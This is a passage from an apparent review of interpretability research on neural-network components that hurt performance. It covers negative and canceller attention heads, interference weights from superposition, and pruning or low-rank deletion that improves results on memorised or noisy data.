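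The improvement is tiny, but it is in the same loss that training minimised, on nearly the same kind of data. Training probably missed it because the harmful connection isn't a free parameter. The residual stream automatically carries the token vectors to every later layer, so training can't shrink them without also changing the first layer's input and how the model computes its logits. Training could make the first layer subtract them, but that would use some of the layer's capacity.

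### The part negative heads play in self-repair

Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair that complicates ablation experiments. When all three name movers are ablated, as in Gong and colleagues' experiment, other heads make up for most of the loss. Wang and colleagues found that the negative heads provided part of this compensation. Both pushed the correct name down less than before, and L10H7 began to contribute positively to the logit difference.

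If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 have little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the input that these heads receive from the name movers. Both heads had attended more to the correct name than to the wrong one, but after the replacement they attended to the two almost equally.

To measure how much of the repair came from this, the researchers compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers. The change in the two negative heads' contributions was 39% of the total change across all later components. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it and start copying it themselves when the name movers are gone.

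The negative heads compensate for each other too. L11H10 suppresses a token less if L10H7 has already suppressed it. Removing L10H7 leaves the prediction stronger, so L11H10 suppresses it more. The measured harm from removing one negative head therefore depends partly on how well the other takes over.

Wang and his co-authors guessed that self-repair on the name task comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't be the only reason for copy suppression, because copy suppression also occurs, more weakly, in Pythia models trained without dropout.

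### Negative heads in other models

The version of *Copy Suppression* published a year later (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar heads in several model families. It scored every head on how much it lowered the right name on the name sentences, and on how much it lowered the right token when a random sequence repeated. The second score measures the anti-copying behaviour that Olsson and her co-workers had found. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked first on both in the original comparison.

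This suggests that two behaviours that seemed task-specific often come from one general mechanism. But on ordinary text, some heads showed copy suppression without the anti-copying behaviour, and others showed the reverse.

Negative heads appeared in models as large as Pythia-6B. Heads that suppress copying also appeared in the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family, but their direct effects were much smaller. The researchers suggest that models with more heads divide this work among more of them. On the name sentences, the Llama 2 models had no clear division between heads that raised the right name and heads that lowered it, so they probably solve the task differently. The detailed analysis of weights and behaviour covers only L10H7.

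In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 Small, also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. On the name sentences, however, it attends to the second mention of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. It contributes more to the model's success than any other head in their analysis, so deleting it would hurt performance.

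The same head, 19.1, does almost nothing on another task, in which the model reads about three coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The head put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is inactive. When the researchers forced it to attend to the two wrong colours instead, accuracy rose to 78.1%. Redirecting three other heads in the same way raised it to 93.7%.

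This isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress. But it shows that a head with weights for suppression isn't harmful in itself. Whether it helps depends on which token it attends to, and the rest of the network largely determines that.

### Writers and cancellers

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) reports heads that seem to do more damage. Its author, Han-yu Wang of the University of Hong Kong, is not the Wang who led the 2022 work. The experiments used three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion weights.

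Each prompt contained four pairs of digits from 0 to 7, each followed by the label A or B, and then a fifth pair with no label. The model had to infer the rule and label the fifth pair. In one family of rules, which Wang calls hierarchical, the rule might be that the label is A if the digits add up to more than 7. In the other, called modular, the label depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

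Wang first picked 20 to 30 heads per model and task, mostly heads whose direct effect on the answer changed when the labels in the examples were shuffled. Wang then used pairs of prompts that ended with the same question but demonstrated different rules, and measured what share of the resulting change in the answer passed directly through each head. A head that carried a statistically significant share of at least 5% counted as a writer if it moved the answer in the right direction and a canceller if it moved it in the wrong direction. Across the six combinations of model and task, this gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks.

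Wang then zeroed each group on 500 new prompts per combination. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Rules | Model | Intact | Cancellers removed | Writers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 410M | 54.6 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 57.6 |
| Hierarchical | 1B | 57.6 | 60.0 | 41.6 | 45.6 |
| Hierarchical | 1.4B | 60.8 | 65.4 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| Modular | 410M | 55.6 | 59.0 | 54.8 | 64.0 |
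| Modular | 1B | 54.6 | 58.2 | 31.2 | 38.6 |
| Modular | 1.4B | 56.2 | 59.8 | 55.6 | 50.4 |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Selection can't explain these gains, because Wang fixed the groups before testing them on the new prompts. Chance could still explain the smallest gain. If a removal changes a fifth of the answers at random, the change in accuracy over 500 prompts has a standard deviation of 2 points.

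Wang also measured how much the model favoured the right label, using the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. For the smallest model on the hierarchical rules, removing the writers lowered this by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups changed it by 0.00. Someone who removed all 14 heads together and looked only at this measure would have concluded that the heads did nothing.

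The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. The intact models were right only 54.6% to 60.8% of the time, and guessing at random between two labels would be right half the time. If Wang drew the digit pairs evenly and one label always meant that the rule's condition was false, always giving that label would be right about 61% of the time on the hierarchical rules and 71% on the modular ones. Any ablation that made a model favour that label could therefore raise accuracy without helping the model to follow the rule.

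Some of the results fit this explanation. Removing the writers from the 1-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on the modular rules to 31.2%, which is far below chance and close to the 29% it would get by always giving the other label.

Mean ablation helps test this, because it preserves any constant preference a head has for one label. Replacing the cancellers' outputs with their averages raised accuracy in five of the six cases, by up to 7.4 points, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other. But doing the same to the writers also raised accuracy on the modular rules, by 4.0 to 8.8 points. If the writers were helping the models apply those rules, removing them should have lowered accuracy. The models may score better on the modular rules when the examples influence them less, whichever way a head pushes. Separate accuracy figures for A and B would help settle this.

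Whether cancellers hurt performance depends on the task. When Wang removed the six hierarchical cancellers from the smallest model on an antonym task, the right answer's logit fell by 1.56, so the group was helping. On questions about capital cities, removing cancellers raised the right answer's logit slightly. Among the cancellers, head L11H4 had the strongest direct push towards the wrong label on both kinds of digit rule, but it slightly supported the right answer on antonyms and had almost no effect on capitals.

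Copy suppression may explain part of what the cancellers do, since the labels A and B usually both appear in the prompt, but it doesn't seem to be the full explanation. If the cancellers only suppressed what the writers had promoted, removing both groups would have the same effect as removing the writers alone. In the smallest model on the hierarchical rules, the effect was 0.00 nats for removing both groups and −0.25 nats for removing the writers alone, so the cancellers seem to have kept opposing the right label without the writers. They could still be suppressing predictions made by other components.

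Copy suppression on the name sentences reduces the model's confidence without changing its first choice. The cancellers also affected accuracy, because they changed the first choice on some prompts. But the model's preference between A and B was so weak that a small push in either direction could be enough to change its choice.

Wang's tests cover digit rules, antonyms and capitals, but not general text. L10H7 would also have looked harmful if tested only on the name sentences, and its benefit became clear only when researchers measured the loss on a broad sample of web text. An equivalent test would ablate the cancellers while the Pythia models predict text from the Pile, the models' training data. If the loss rises, the cancellers are useful overall even though they hurt on digit rules, and if it falls, training missed an available improvement.

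## Harmful weights caused by packing many features into few dimensions

The cancellers may be useful on general text, but other connections are harmful even on the training data and stay in the network because it has no separate weight for them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes simple cases in small transformers with one layer of attention heads and no neurons. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current word is "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep" and raises the logits of likely next words. Each increase is the product of how strongly the head attends from the current word to "keep" and how much attending to "keep" raises the next word's logit.

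With made-up values of 0.8 and 0.5 for the attention from "in" and "at", and 3 and 2 for the push towards "mind" and "bay", the four products are:

| Current word | Increase for "mind" | Increase for "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| at | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". To stop promoting "in bay", training would have to reduce either the attention from "in" or the push towards "bay", and each is needed for a correct phrase. Elhage and his co-authors often saw such errors. They thought the trade was probably good for the model, but left open how much loss the errors cause and whether larger models also make them.

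### A harmful connection at the best possible setting

A smaller example shows that such a connection can survive perfect training. It uses only textbook linear algebra. A network has two inputs and two outputs, and the correct connections between them are:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| To output 2 | 1 | 0 |

Between the inputs and the outputs, the network has room for only one number, h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂. Its outputs are w₁h and w₂h, so the connection from input 1 to output 2, for instance, is w₂u₁. The network has four weights and four connections, but it can't choose the connections freely, because the two diagonal products always match:

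(w₁u₁) × (w₂u₂) = (w₁u₂) × (w₂u₁)

A matrix with this property has rank one (or is all zeros). The correct matrix doesn't have it, since 2 × 0 is not 1 × 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, the average squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the network's connections and the correct ones. The best the network can do is:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
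|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 2.061 | 0.854 |
| To output 2 | 0.854 | 0.354 |

The squared error is 0.172, and 0.125 of that comes from the bottom-right corner, which should be 0. Setting only the corner to 0 would cut the error to 0.047. But no choice of the four weights can produce that matrix, because one diagonal product would be 0 and the other 0.729.

Gradient descent can't make the improvement either. One solution has u₁ = w₁ = 1.436 and u₂ = w₂ = 0.595. Lowering w₂ shrinks the corner, but it also shrinks the connection from input 1 to output 2, which is already below its target of 1. The slope of the error with respect to w₂ is

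2 × (0.354 × 0.595 − 0.146 × 1.436) = 0

Cutting w₂ by 10% reduces the corner to 0.318 and its neighbour to 0.768, and raises the error to 0.180. If the corner were a separate weight, the slope with respect to it would be 0.707, and training would quickly bring it to 0. The earlier result about slopes at a stationary point covers only weights that training can adjust separately.

A second number in the middle would let the network match the correct matrix exactly. The harmful entry is therefore a result of the narrow middle, and training has found the best weights possible with only one number there.

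### Superposition and virtual weights

The residual stream of a transformer is also a bottleneck. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French", and there is good evidence that networks often represent a feature as a direction in the stream. A stream with 256 dimensions has room for only 256 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it seem slightly active too.

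Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When most features were active most of the time, the networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. When features were rarely active, networks that ended in a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, stored more features than they had dimensions, but purely linear networks never did.

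Five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Activating one feature at strength 1 then gives readings of about 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU would also remove the false positive readings, but it would lower the true reading to 0.69. Errors get worse when several features are active together, which seldom happens if features are rare.

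The connections between features have to share space too. A virtual weight, a term from the 2021 work, is the effective connection between something that one part of a transformer writes to the residual stream and something that a later part reads from it. If W_out is the matrix that writes and W_in is the matrix that reads, the virtual weights are the entries of

V = W_in × W_out

In a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions, the direct path from the current token to the next-token logits contains about 17 million virtual weights (4,096 × 4,096). Training sets all of them by adjusting two matrices that together have about two million weights. Chris Olah calls this weight superposition in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023).

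### Interference weights in toy models

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between an observed virtual weight and its ideal value, roughly the value it would have if features didn't have to share dimensions. Under the second, an interference weight is one whose removal lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

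In the two-by-two example, all four entries contain some interference under the first definition, because none is exactly right. Only the corner entry is an interference weight under the second definition. Deleting the 2.061 entry would do far more harm than leaving it 0.061 too large.

Olah and his co-authors trained two copies of a network that passed 100 features through 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. These networks had not finished training. When the researchers trained a pair for longer, the useful weights matched perfectly but the interference weights still didn't, so unfinished training can't be the only reason the interference weights differ.

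In a more complicated version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and harmful weights overlapped in size, so deleting all the small ones would remove some useful weights and leave some harmful ones. The researchers asked readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

### A harmful weight in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a transformer trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million weights. They left out the usual rescaling steps so that every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

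Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the neurons' combined output using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They added the transcoder's small errors back in so the model's predictions stayed the same. Then they multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, including the connections that determine where heads attend. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for each weight in the original model.

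They measured two properties of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, in either direction. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's logit, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[ s² × p × (1 − p) ]

where s is how active the source is, p is the probability the model gives the token, and E is the average over text. This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. A large weight can have almost no effectiveness if the token it promotes is never plausible when the source is active.

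Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is set to zero, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For the same kind of weight,

helpfulness = E[ ln(1 − p × (1 − e^(−sw))) + s × w × y ]

where y is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it didn't. The first term is the cost of taking probability away from all the other tokens, and the second is the reward when the promoted token is right.

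The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model reads as several tokens. After the token "IN", the next token should be "E". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Because y is always 0 for this weight, it raises the loss whenever it has any effect. For instance, if w were 2 and the model gave "utions" a probability of 0.1%, removing the weight would lower the loss on that token by about 0.0009 nats.

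If the model had a separate weight for this pair, every occurrence of "IN" in training would have pushed that weight down. Overfitting can't explain the harmful weight, since the training data contained no example of the pair to memorise.

The weight does very little harm, because other paths make "utions" very improbable. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top two promoted "T" and "E", both sensible continuations in capitals.

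The size of a weight was a better guide to whether it helped for some features than for others. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text promoted pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful. A feature that mainly responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages had its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script, and these were ineffective or harmful. Even that feature's more effective weights included some harmful ones along with the helpful ones.

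### How many virtual weights are harmful

To estimate how common harmful weights are, the researchers drew 7,765 virtual weights at random and measured each one's helpfulness over a billion tokens. They needed so much text because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and these effects nearly cancel.

On average, 47.6% of the sampled weights were helpful, about 13% had no effect at all, and roughly two in five were harmful. Many of these average effects are too close to zero for their sign to be reliable. Even so, tens of percent of all weights were helpful with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. With a billion tokens, though, even a negligible effect on the loss can be distinguishable from zero.

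The total help and harm are much less balanced than the numbers of helpful and harmful weights. Counting each weight's effect separately, the helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss by a total of 0.000144 nats, and the harmful ones raised it by 0.0000112. The average harmful weight therefore does about a tenth as much harm as the average helpful weight does good. In a separate sample that included more of the weights with large effects, those with the largest effects were all helpful. Within every group of connections, the largest helpful effect was at least ten times the largest harmful one.

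Scaling the random sample up to all 331 million weights gives a total harm of about 0.5 nats and a total help of about 6 nats. These totals are at least plausible in size, since the model's test loss of 3.38 nats is 4.94 lower than the loss from guessing evenly among all 4,096 tokens. But the 0.5 is very rough, because random error in the individual measurements inflates both totals and the effects of removing many weights together don't simply add up.

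Turner and his co-authors removed the least effective weights rather than all the harmful ones, because measuring every weight's helpfulness takes a lot of computation even in a model this small. Deleting 45% of the virtual weights raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.0001 nats, deleting 70% raised it by 0.01, and deleting 85% by 0.07. These small increases are unsurprising, since filtering by effectiveness removes weak helpful weights along with weak harmful ones.

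The model's training loss was still falling when training stopped, so some of its harmful weights might have shrunk with more training. The study doesn't separate these from the harmful weights that are unavoidable because features share dimensions. Training the same model for several times as long and repeating the measurements would help tell them apart.

### Removing interference weights together

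A toy network improves when researchers remove its interference weights as a group. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the more complicated 2025 toy model, with 128 input features, 16 dimensions and 128 outputs. They fixed the matrix that compresses the inputs at random values and trained only the matrix that expands them and one constant per output. Training could therefore adjust only 16 weights to set each output's connections to the 128 inputs, and nearly all of those connections should have been zero.

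They then froze the network and put an adjustable gate on each of its 16,384 virtual weights. At each step they picked a random number of weights to keep and used gradient descent to learn which ones gave the lowest error. This produced a ranking of all the virtual weights. When they kept only the top-ranked weights and set the rest to zero, the test loss was lower than that of the complete network.

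The toy network is a favourable case because the researchers built the task so that most connections should be zero. Learning the ranking also involved further training on the task. Still, the gates could only weaken or remove connections, so the gain shows that the trained network contained connections that hurt its performance.

Arora et al. learned the ranking for groups of weights because testing weights one at a time can mislead when they interact. In Turner et al.'s language model, for example, one feature responds to line breaks in code, and its largest positive direct inputs come from the token's position in the text. A second set of position inputs arrives through the attention heads and almost exactly cancels the changes in the first, so their sum stays roughly constant. Removing one set would disrupt the feature far more than removing both.

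The filtered connections generally no longer fit through the network's narrow middle, as in the two-by-two example, so using them means storing the expanded matrix rather than repairing the original network. Ablating a head or neuron needs no extra storage, but it removes all of that part's connections, both helpful and harmful.

Interference might still explain some gains from deleting whole heads, although none of the head-removal experiments described earlier tested for it. For example, deleting the head for "keep … in mind" would help on a test where the main likely error was "keep … in bay". The 2023 *Circuits Updates* also describe toy transformers that had to learn more incompatible patterns than they had heads. Each pattern was spread over at least two heads, so one head's output could look wrong until another's was added.

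### The choice of features

Whether a connection counts as harmful depends on which features it connects. The two-by-two network shows this exactly. Instead of describing its inputs and outputs by the original two numbers, one can use two mixtures of them, in the directions (0.924, 0.383) and (−0.383, 0.924). The correct matrix and the network's matrix then become:

| | Correct | Network |
|---|---|---|
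| First mixture to itself | 2.414 | 2.414 |
| Second mixture to itself | −0.414 | 0 |
| Between the mixtures | 0 | 0 |

The network and its error of 0.172 are unchanged, but there is no longer a harmful connection to remove. One connection is exactly right and another is missing.

The "utions" result is less open to this objection, because both ends of the connection are tokens, and the vocabulary is a natural way to describe a language model's inputs and predictions. The connections to and from the transcoder's features depend more on the researchers' choices, and several of those features still respond to more than one thing. Turner and colleagues also suspect that a different set of features, perhaps based on languages or parts of speech, could describe the same model with far fewer connections.

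Whether overlap between features does harm also depends on the data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists recording which of 10,000 words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Words that tend to occur together got overlapping directions, so "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". This overlap would be an error if the features were unrelated, but here it often helped.

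Suppose a network reconstructs "Christmas" at 0.7 when the word is present, and a connection from "December" adds 0.3 whenever that word appears. In a passage with both words, the connection cuts the squared error from 0.09 to 0. In a passage with only "December", it raises the error from 0 to 0.09. The connection is therefore helpful if more than half of the passages with "December" also contain "Christmas", and harmful if fewer do. The same connection could be useful on a collection of greeting cards and harmful on weather reports.

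### Larger models

Nobody has measured how much interference harms a large language model's performance in total. Larger models have more dimensions, but they probably also represent many more features, so their features could be more or less crowded. They also have many layers with rescaling steps between them, so a virtual weight's effect can depend on everything else in the residual stream.

The number of connections is a further obstacle. Olah and colleagues were working with tens of millions of features in 2025 and worried that they would eventually need billions. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs, and measuring directly whether each connection helps means removing connections one at a time and measuring the loss. Researchers can do this for a small sample, or use substitutes that take less computation, such as how often two features are active together.

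Anthropic researchers applied such a substitute to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Many of its virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. The researchers suggested these were interference weights. But a connection that is never used can't raise the loss on that text, so the observation doesn't show how many of the model's connections do harm.

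## Parts that fit the training examples but hurt on new ones

Interference weights can raise the loss on the training data. Overfitting instead produces parts that lower the loss on the training examples but raise it on other examples from the same source.

### A neuron that stores one wrong label

Suppose a network is trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative using 1,000 reviews, one of which is favourable but mislabelled "negative". Without one particular neuron, the network assigns 99% probability to the true sentiment of every review. Its loss is 0.010 nats on each correctly labelled review and 4.605 nats on the mislabelled one.

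The remaining neuron activates only for reviews that contain an odd phrase from the mislabelled one. It shifts the difference between the two logits by 9.19, which turns a 99% probability of "positive" into a 99% probability of "negative". No other training review contains the phrase, but one in 1,000 new reviews does, and those reviews are favourable.

| | Average training loss | Average loss on new reviews |
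|---|---|---|
| With the neuron | 0.0101 | 0.0146 |
| Without the neuron | 0.0146 | 0.0101 |

Deleting the neuron raises the training loss by almost half but cuts the loss on new reviews by nearly a third. Training can converge completely and still leave this neuron in place. The earlier result that removing a last-layer neuron can't lower the loss at a stationary point applies only to the training loss.

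More data would make the neuron useless. If the training set contained 100 favourable reviews with the unusual phrase, one of them mislabelled as negative, giving "negative" a probability of 1% on all of them would minimize training loss, and the rest of the network already does that.

### Pruning followed by retraining

Since *Optimal Brain Damage*, researchers have often found that pruned networks do better on new data. Many attribute this to reduced overfitting, because a network with fewer weights has less capacity to memorise chance patterns in its training set. But most of this evidence comes from networks that were trained further after pruning, so any gain in those networks reflects the combined effect of the pruning and the extra training.

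The best-known example is Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained the smaller network again. At moderate levels of pruning, some of these smaller networks, which they called winning tickets, learned faster than the original and reached higher test accuracy. But the winning tickets were retrained, so their higher accuracy doesn't show that the deleted weights harmed the original trained network.

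Both researchers later worked on *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022), which separated the effect of deleting weights from the effect of the extra training. (Tian Jin, who led the study, is not the Jin who worked on stored knowledge versus the prompt.) The team pruned image classifiers in rounds, each time deleting the smallest weights, returning the learning rate to an earlier, higher value and training again. For comparison, they trained other copies in exactly the same way without deleting anything.

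On ordinary data, the unpruned copies did at least as well as the best pruned ones, so the benefit of pruning there came from the longer training. At the best level of pruning, even the training loss was lower than in the original network. Unfinished training can explain this, but overfitting can't.

The result changed when the researchers gave some of the training images random wrong labels. Pruning then beat longer training without pruning on nine of 13 benchmarks. For VGG-16, an older image network, pruning raised test accuracy by 5.2 points when 15% of the labels were wrong, 16.1 points at 30% and 34.6 points at 60%.

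The training losses show why. The unpruned VGG-16 had memorised the wrong labels almost as well as it had learned the right ones, with a loss only 0.03 to 0.13 nats higher on the mislabelled images. The best pruned versions still fitted the correctly labelled images but no longer fitted many of the mislabelled ones, and the gap was 1.38 to 2.97 nats.

This looks like the film-review neuron on a large scale, but Jin and colleagues got similar results by training narrower networks from scratch. With wrong labels in the data, the narrower networks came within 2.1 points of the pruned ones. So the benefit came from having fewer weights during training, and the experiment doesn't identify particular harmful weights in the finished network. In *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) reach a related theoretical conclusion for networks pruned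 before training, when there are no trained parts to remove. Their guarantee for performance on new data improves with more pruning, up to a threshold. With far too much pruning, the network can still memorise its training set but does no better than guessing on new data.

Jin and colleagues also cite Bartoldson and co-workers, who found that pruning methods that caused a bigger drop in test accuracy right after deletion tended to give better final test accuracy. A network can therefore benefit from pruning and retraining even if removal alone hurts it.

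### Memorised answers in a network that adds

A tiny transformer is the clearest example of a network that holds both a general solution and memorised answers in the same weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 makes 37. It trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay.

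The network soon got every training pair right but failed on most unseen pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The general solution treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, so counting past 112 brings the angle back to its starting point. The network combines the angles of a and b and gives each candidate answer c a logit made up of terms proportional to

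cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

with one term for each of several values of k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single frequency would separate the candidates poorly: at k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two terms puts it far below the right one.

This network used five key frequencies out of the 56 available: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To see whether it needed anything else, the researchers wrote the finished network's logits as a sum of waves and set every wave outside the general solution to zero. The loss on unseen pairs fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. In four more runs with different random starting weights, the same procedure cut the loss by 70% to 74%. Deleting the key frequencies in those runs raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, well above the 4.7 from assigning equal probability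 to all 113 answers.

With only the key frequencies left, the network's loss is almost the same on training and unseen pairs. The complete network does slightly better on training pairs than on unseen ones, so the other frequencies must still carry some memorised information. Deleting them improves performance on unseen pairs more than on training pairs.

The gain is real but tiny, because the complete network already gives the right answer a probability above 99.9999%. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to memorising. The network computes its cosines only approximately, and Nanda and colleagues lowered the test loss by 12% just by replacing a nonlinear step in the attention calculation with a linear one.

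The memorised part did far more harm earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, deleting the key frequencies hardly affected the loss on the training pairs, because the network was relying on memory. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the deletion raised that loss more and more, so the general solution was taking over. The complete network's loss on unseen pairs stayed high, although it was already falling in a version that kept only the key frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised part at this stage as noise that heavily hampers the general algorithm. From pass 9,400 to about pass 14,000, the memorised part faded and the complete network's loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly.

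Weight decay seems to have removed the memorising solution. Once both solutions fit the training pairs, weight decay favours the general one, which needs smaller weights. Networks trained without weight decay or any other regularisation never went on to generalise. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the general solution needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, credits Varma and colleagues with correctly predicting from this account that a network that has already generalised will go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples.

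Much of the harmful part is inside neurons that the network needs, and no single neuron corresponds to it. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single key frequency. When the researchers reduced these neurons' activity to the waves that the general solution uses, the loss fell by 77%. Deleting the neurons would have removed these useful waves too.

### Deleting the weak directions of a weight matrix

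A similar kind of filtering raises scores in language models. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, wrote a weight matrix W as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input points in the direction v and adds a proportional amount of the direction u to the output. The number σ is the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The method, LASER, keeps the strongest terms of one matrix and deletes the others, with no retraining. For each model and task, the researchers used a fifth of the questions to choose the matrix and the amount to delete, then measured the result on the rest.

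These are the results for GPT-J, the six-billion-weight model from the experiments with false examples:

| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1 | 24.0 | 5.78 | 5.05 |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 51.8 | 65.9 | 3.52 | 2.86 |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 1.27 |
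| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.9 | 55.6 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 | 38.3 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9 | 97.5 | 3.86 | 4.20 |
| Profession from a biography | 75.6 | 82.1 | 4.64 | 4.91 |

On CounterFact, a test of factual knowledge such as a person's mother tongue, the best deletion removed at least 99% of the terms from the matrix that feeds the last layer's neurons. Across GPT-J, RoBERTa and Llama 2, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test, but the loss got worse in six of those 22.

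Some of the gains probably come from a change in which label the model prefers. The gender test compares only the probabilities of "male" and "female". After the deletion, GPT-J nearly always ranked the right word higher, but its loss was 4.20 nats, which corresponds to a probability of only about 1.5% for that word. On epistemic reasoning, a test with two possible labels, Llama 2 improved from 44.8% to 63.4%. RoBERTa and GPT-J both scored exactly 37.1% before the deletion, which suggests that each gave the same label to every question. If so, always giving the other label would score 62.9%, close to Llama 2's result.

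CounterFact has no such shortcut, because the model has to produce the answer itself. On the questions that the deletion corrected, the intact GPT-J had often replied with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak terms, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that the strong and weak terms push the model toward different answers, and that this conflict produces a generic word. The deletion helped most with facts that seldom appear in GPT-J's training text.

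This result fits a conflict between tasks better than it fits overfitting. The researchers also measured GPT-J's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on the Pile's validation set. After the deletion it rose from 4.8 to 5.0, an increase of about 0.04 nats in the loss. If the weak terms mainly held memorised noise, deleting them should have lowered the perplexity. The terms help GPT-J predict unseen text of the kind it trained on but hurt its accuracy on CounterFact. A common word is often a sensible guess in running text, where a sentence can continue in many ways, but it never counts as correct on CounterFact.

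The benefit may not be specific to removing weak terms, either. Zeroing the smallest weights in late layers gave a similar improvement on CounterFact. Removing a matrix entirely could also beat leaving it intact, though keeping a few strong terms worked better still.

### Whole layers and experts

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues removed entire attention layers from five language models without retraining. They started with the layers that changed their input least on eight passages of web text. They didn't use test scores to choose the layers, so the gains can't come from trying many removals and picking the one that happened to score best. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after removing one attention layer.

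| Model | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.3 → 78.0 | 49.4 → 49.1 | 76.3 → 76.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.8 → 81.1 | 77.6 → 81.9 | 81.5 → 81.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.8 → 77.7 | 68.9 → 79.0 | 80.9 → 80.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.3 → 87.3 | 91.9 → 90.8 | 83.5 → 83.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.1 → 86.0 | 89.9 → 89.9 | 80.5 → 80.0 |

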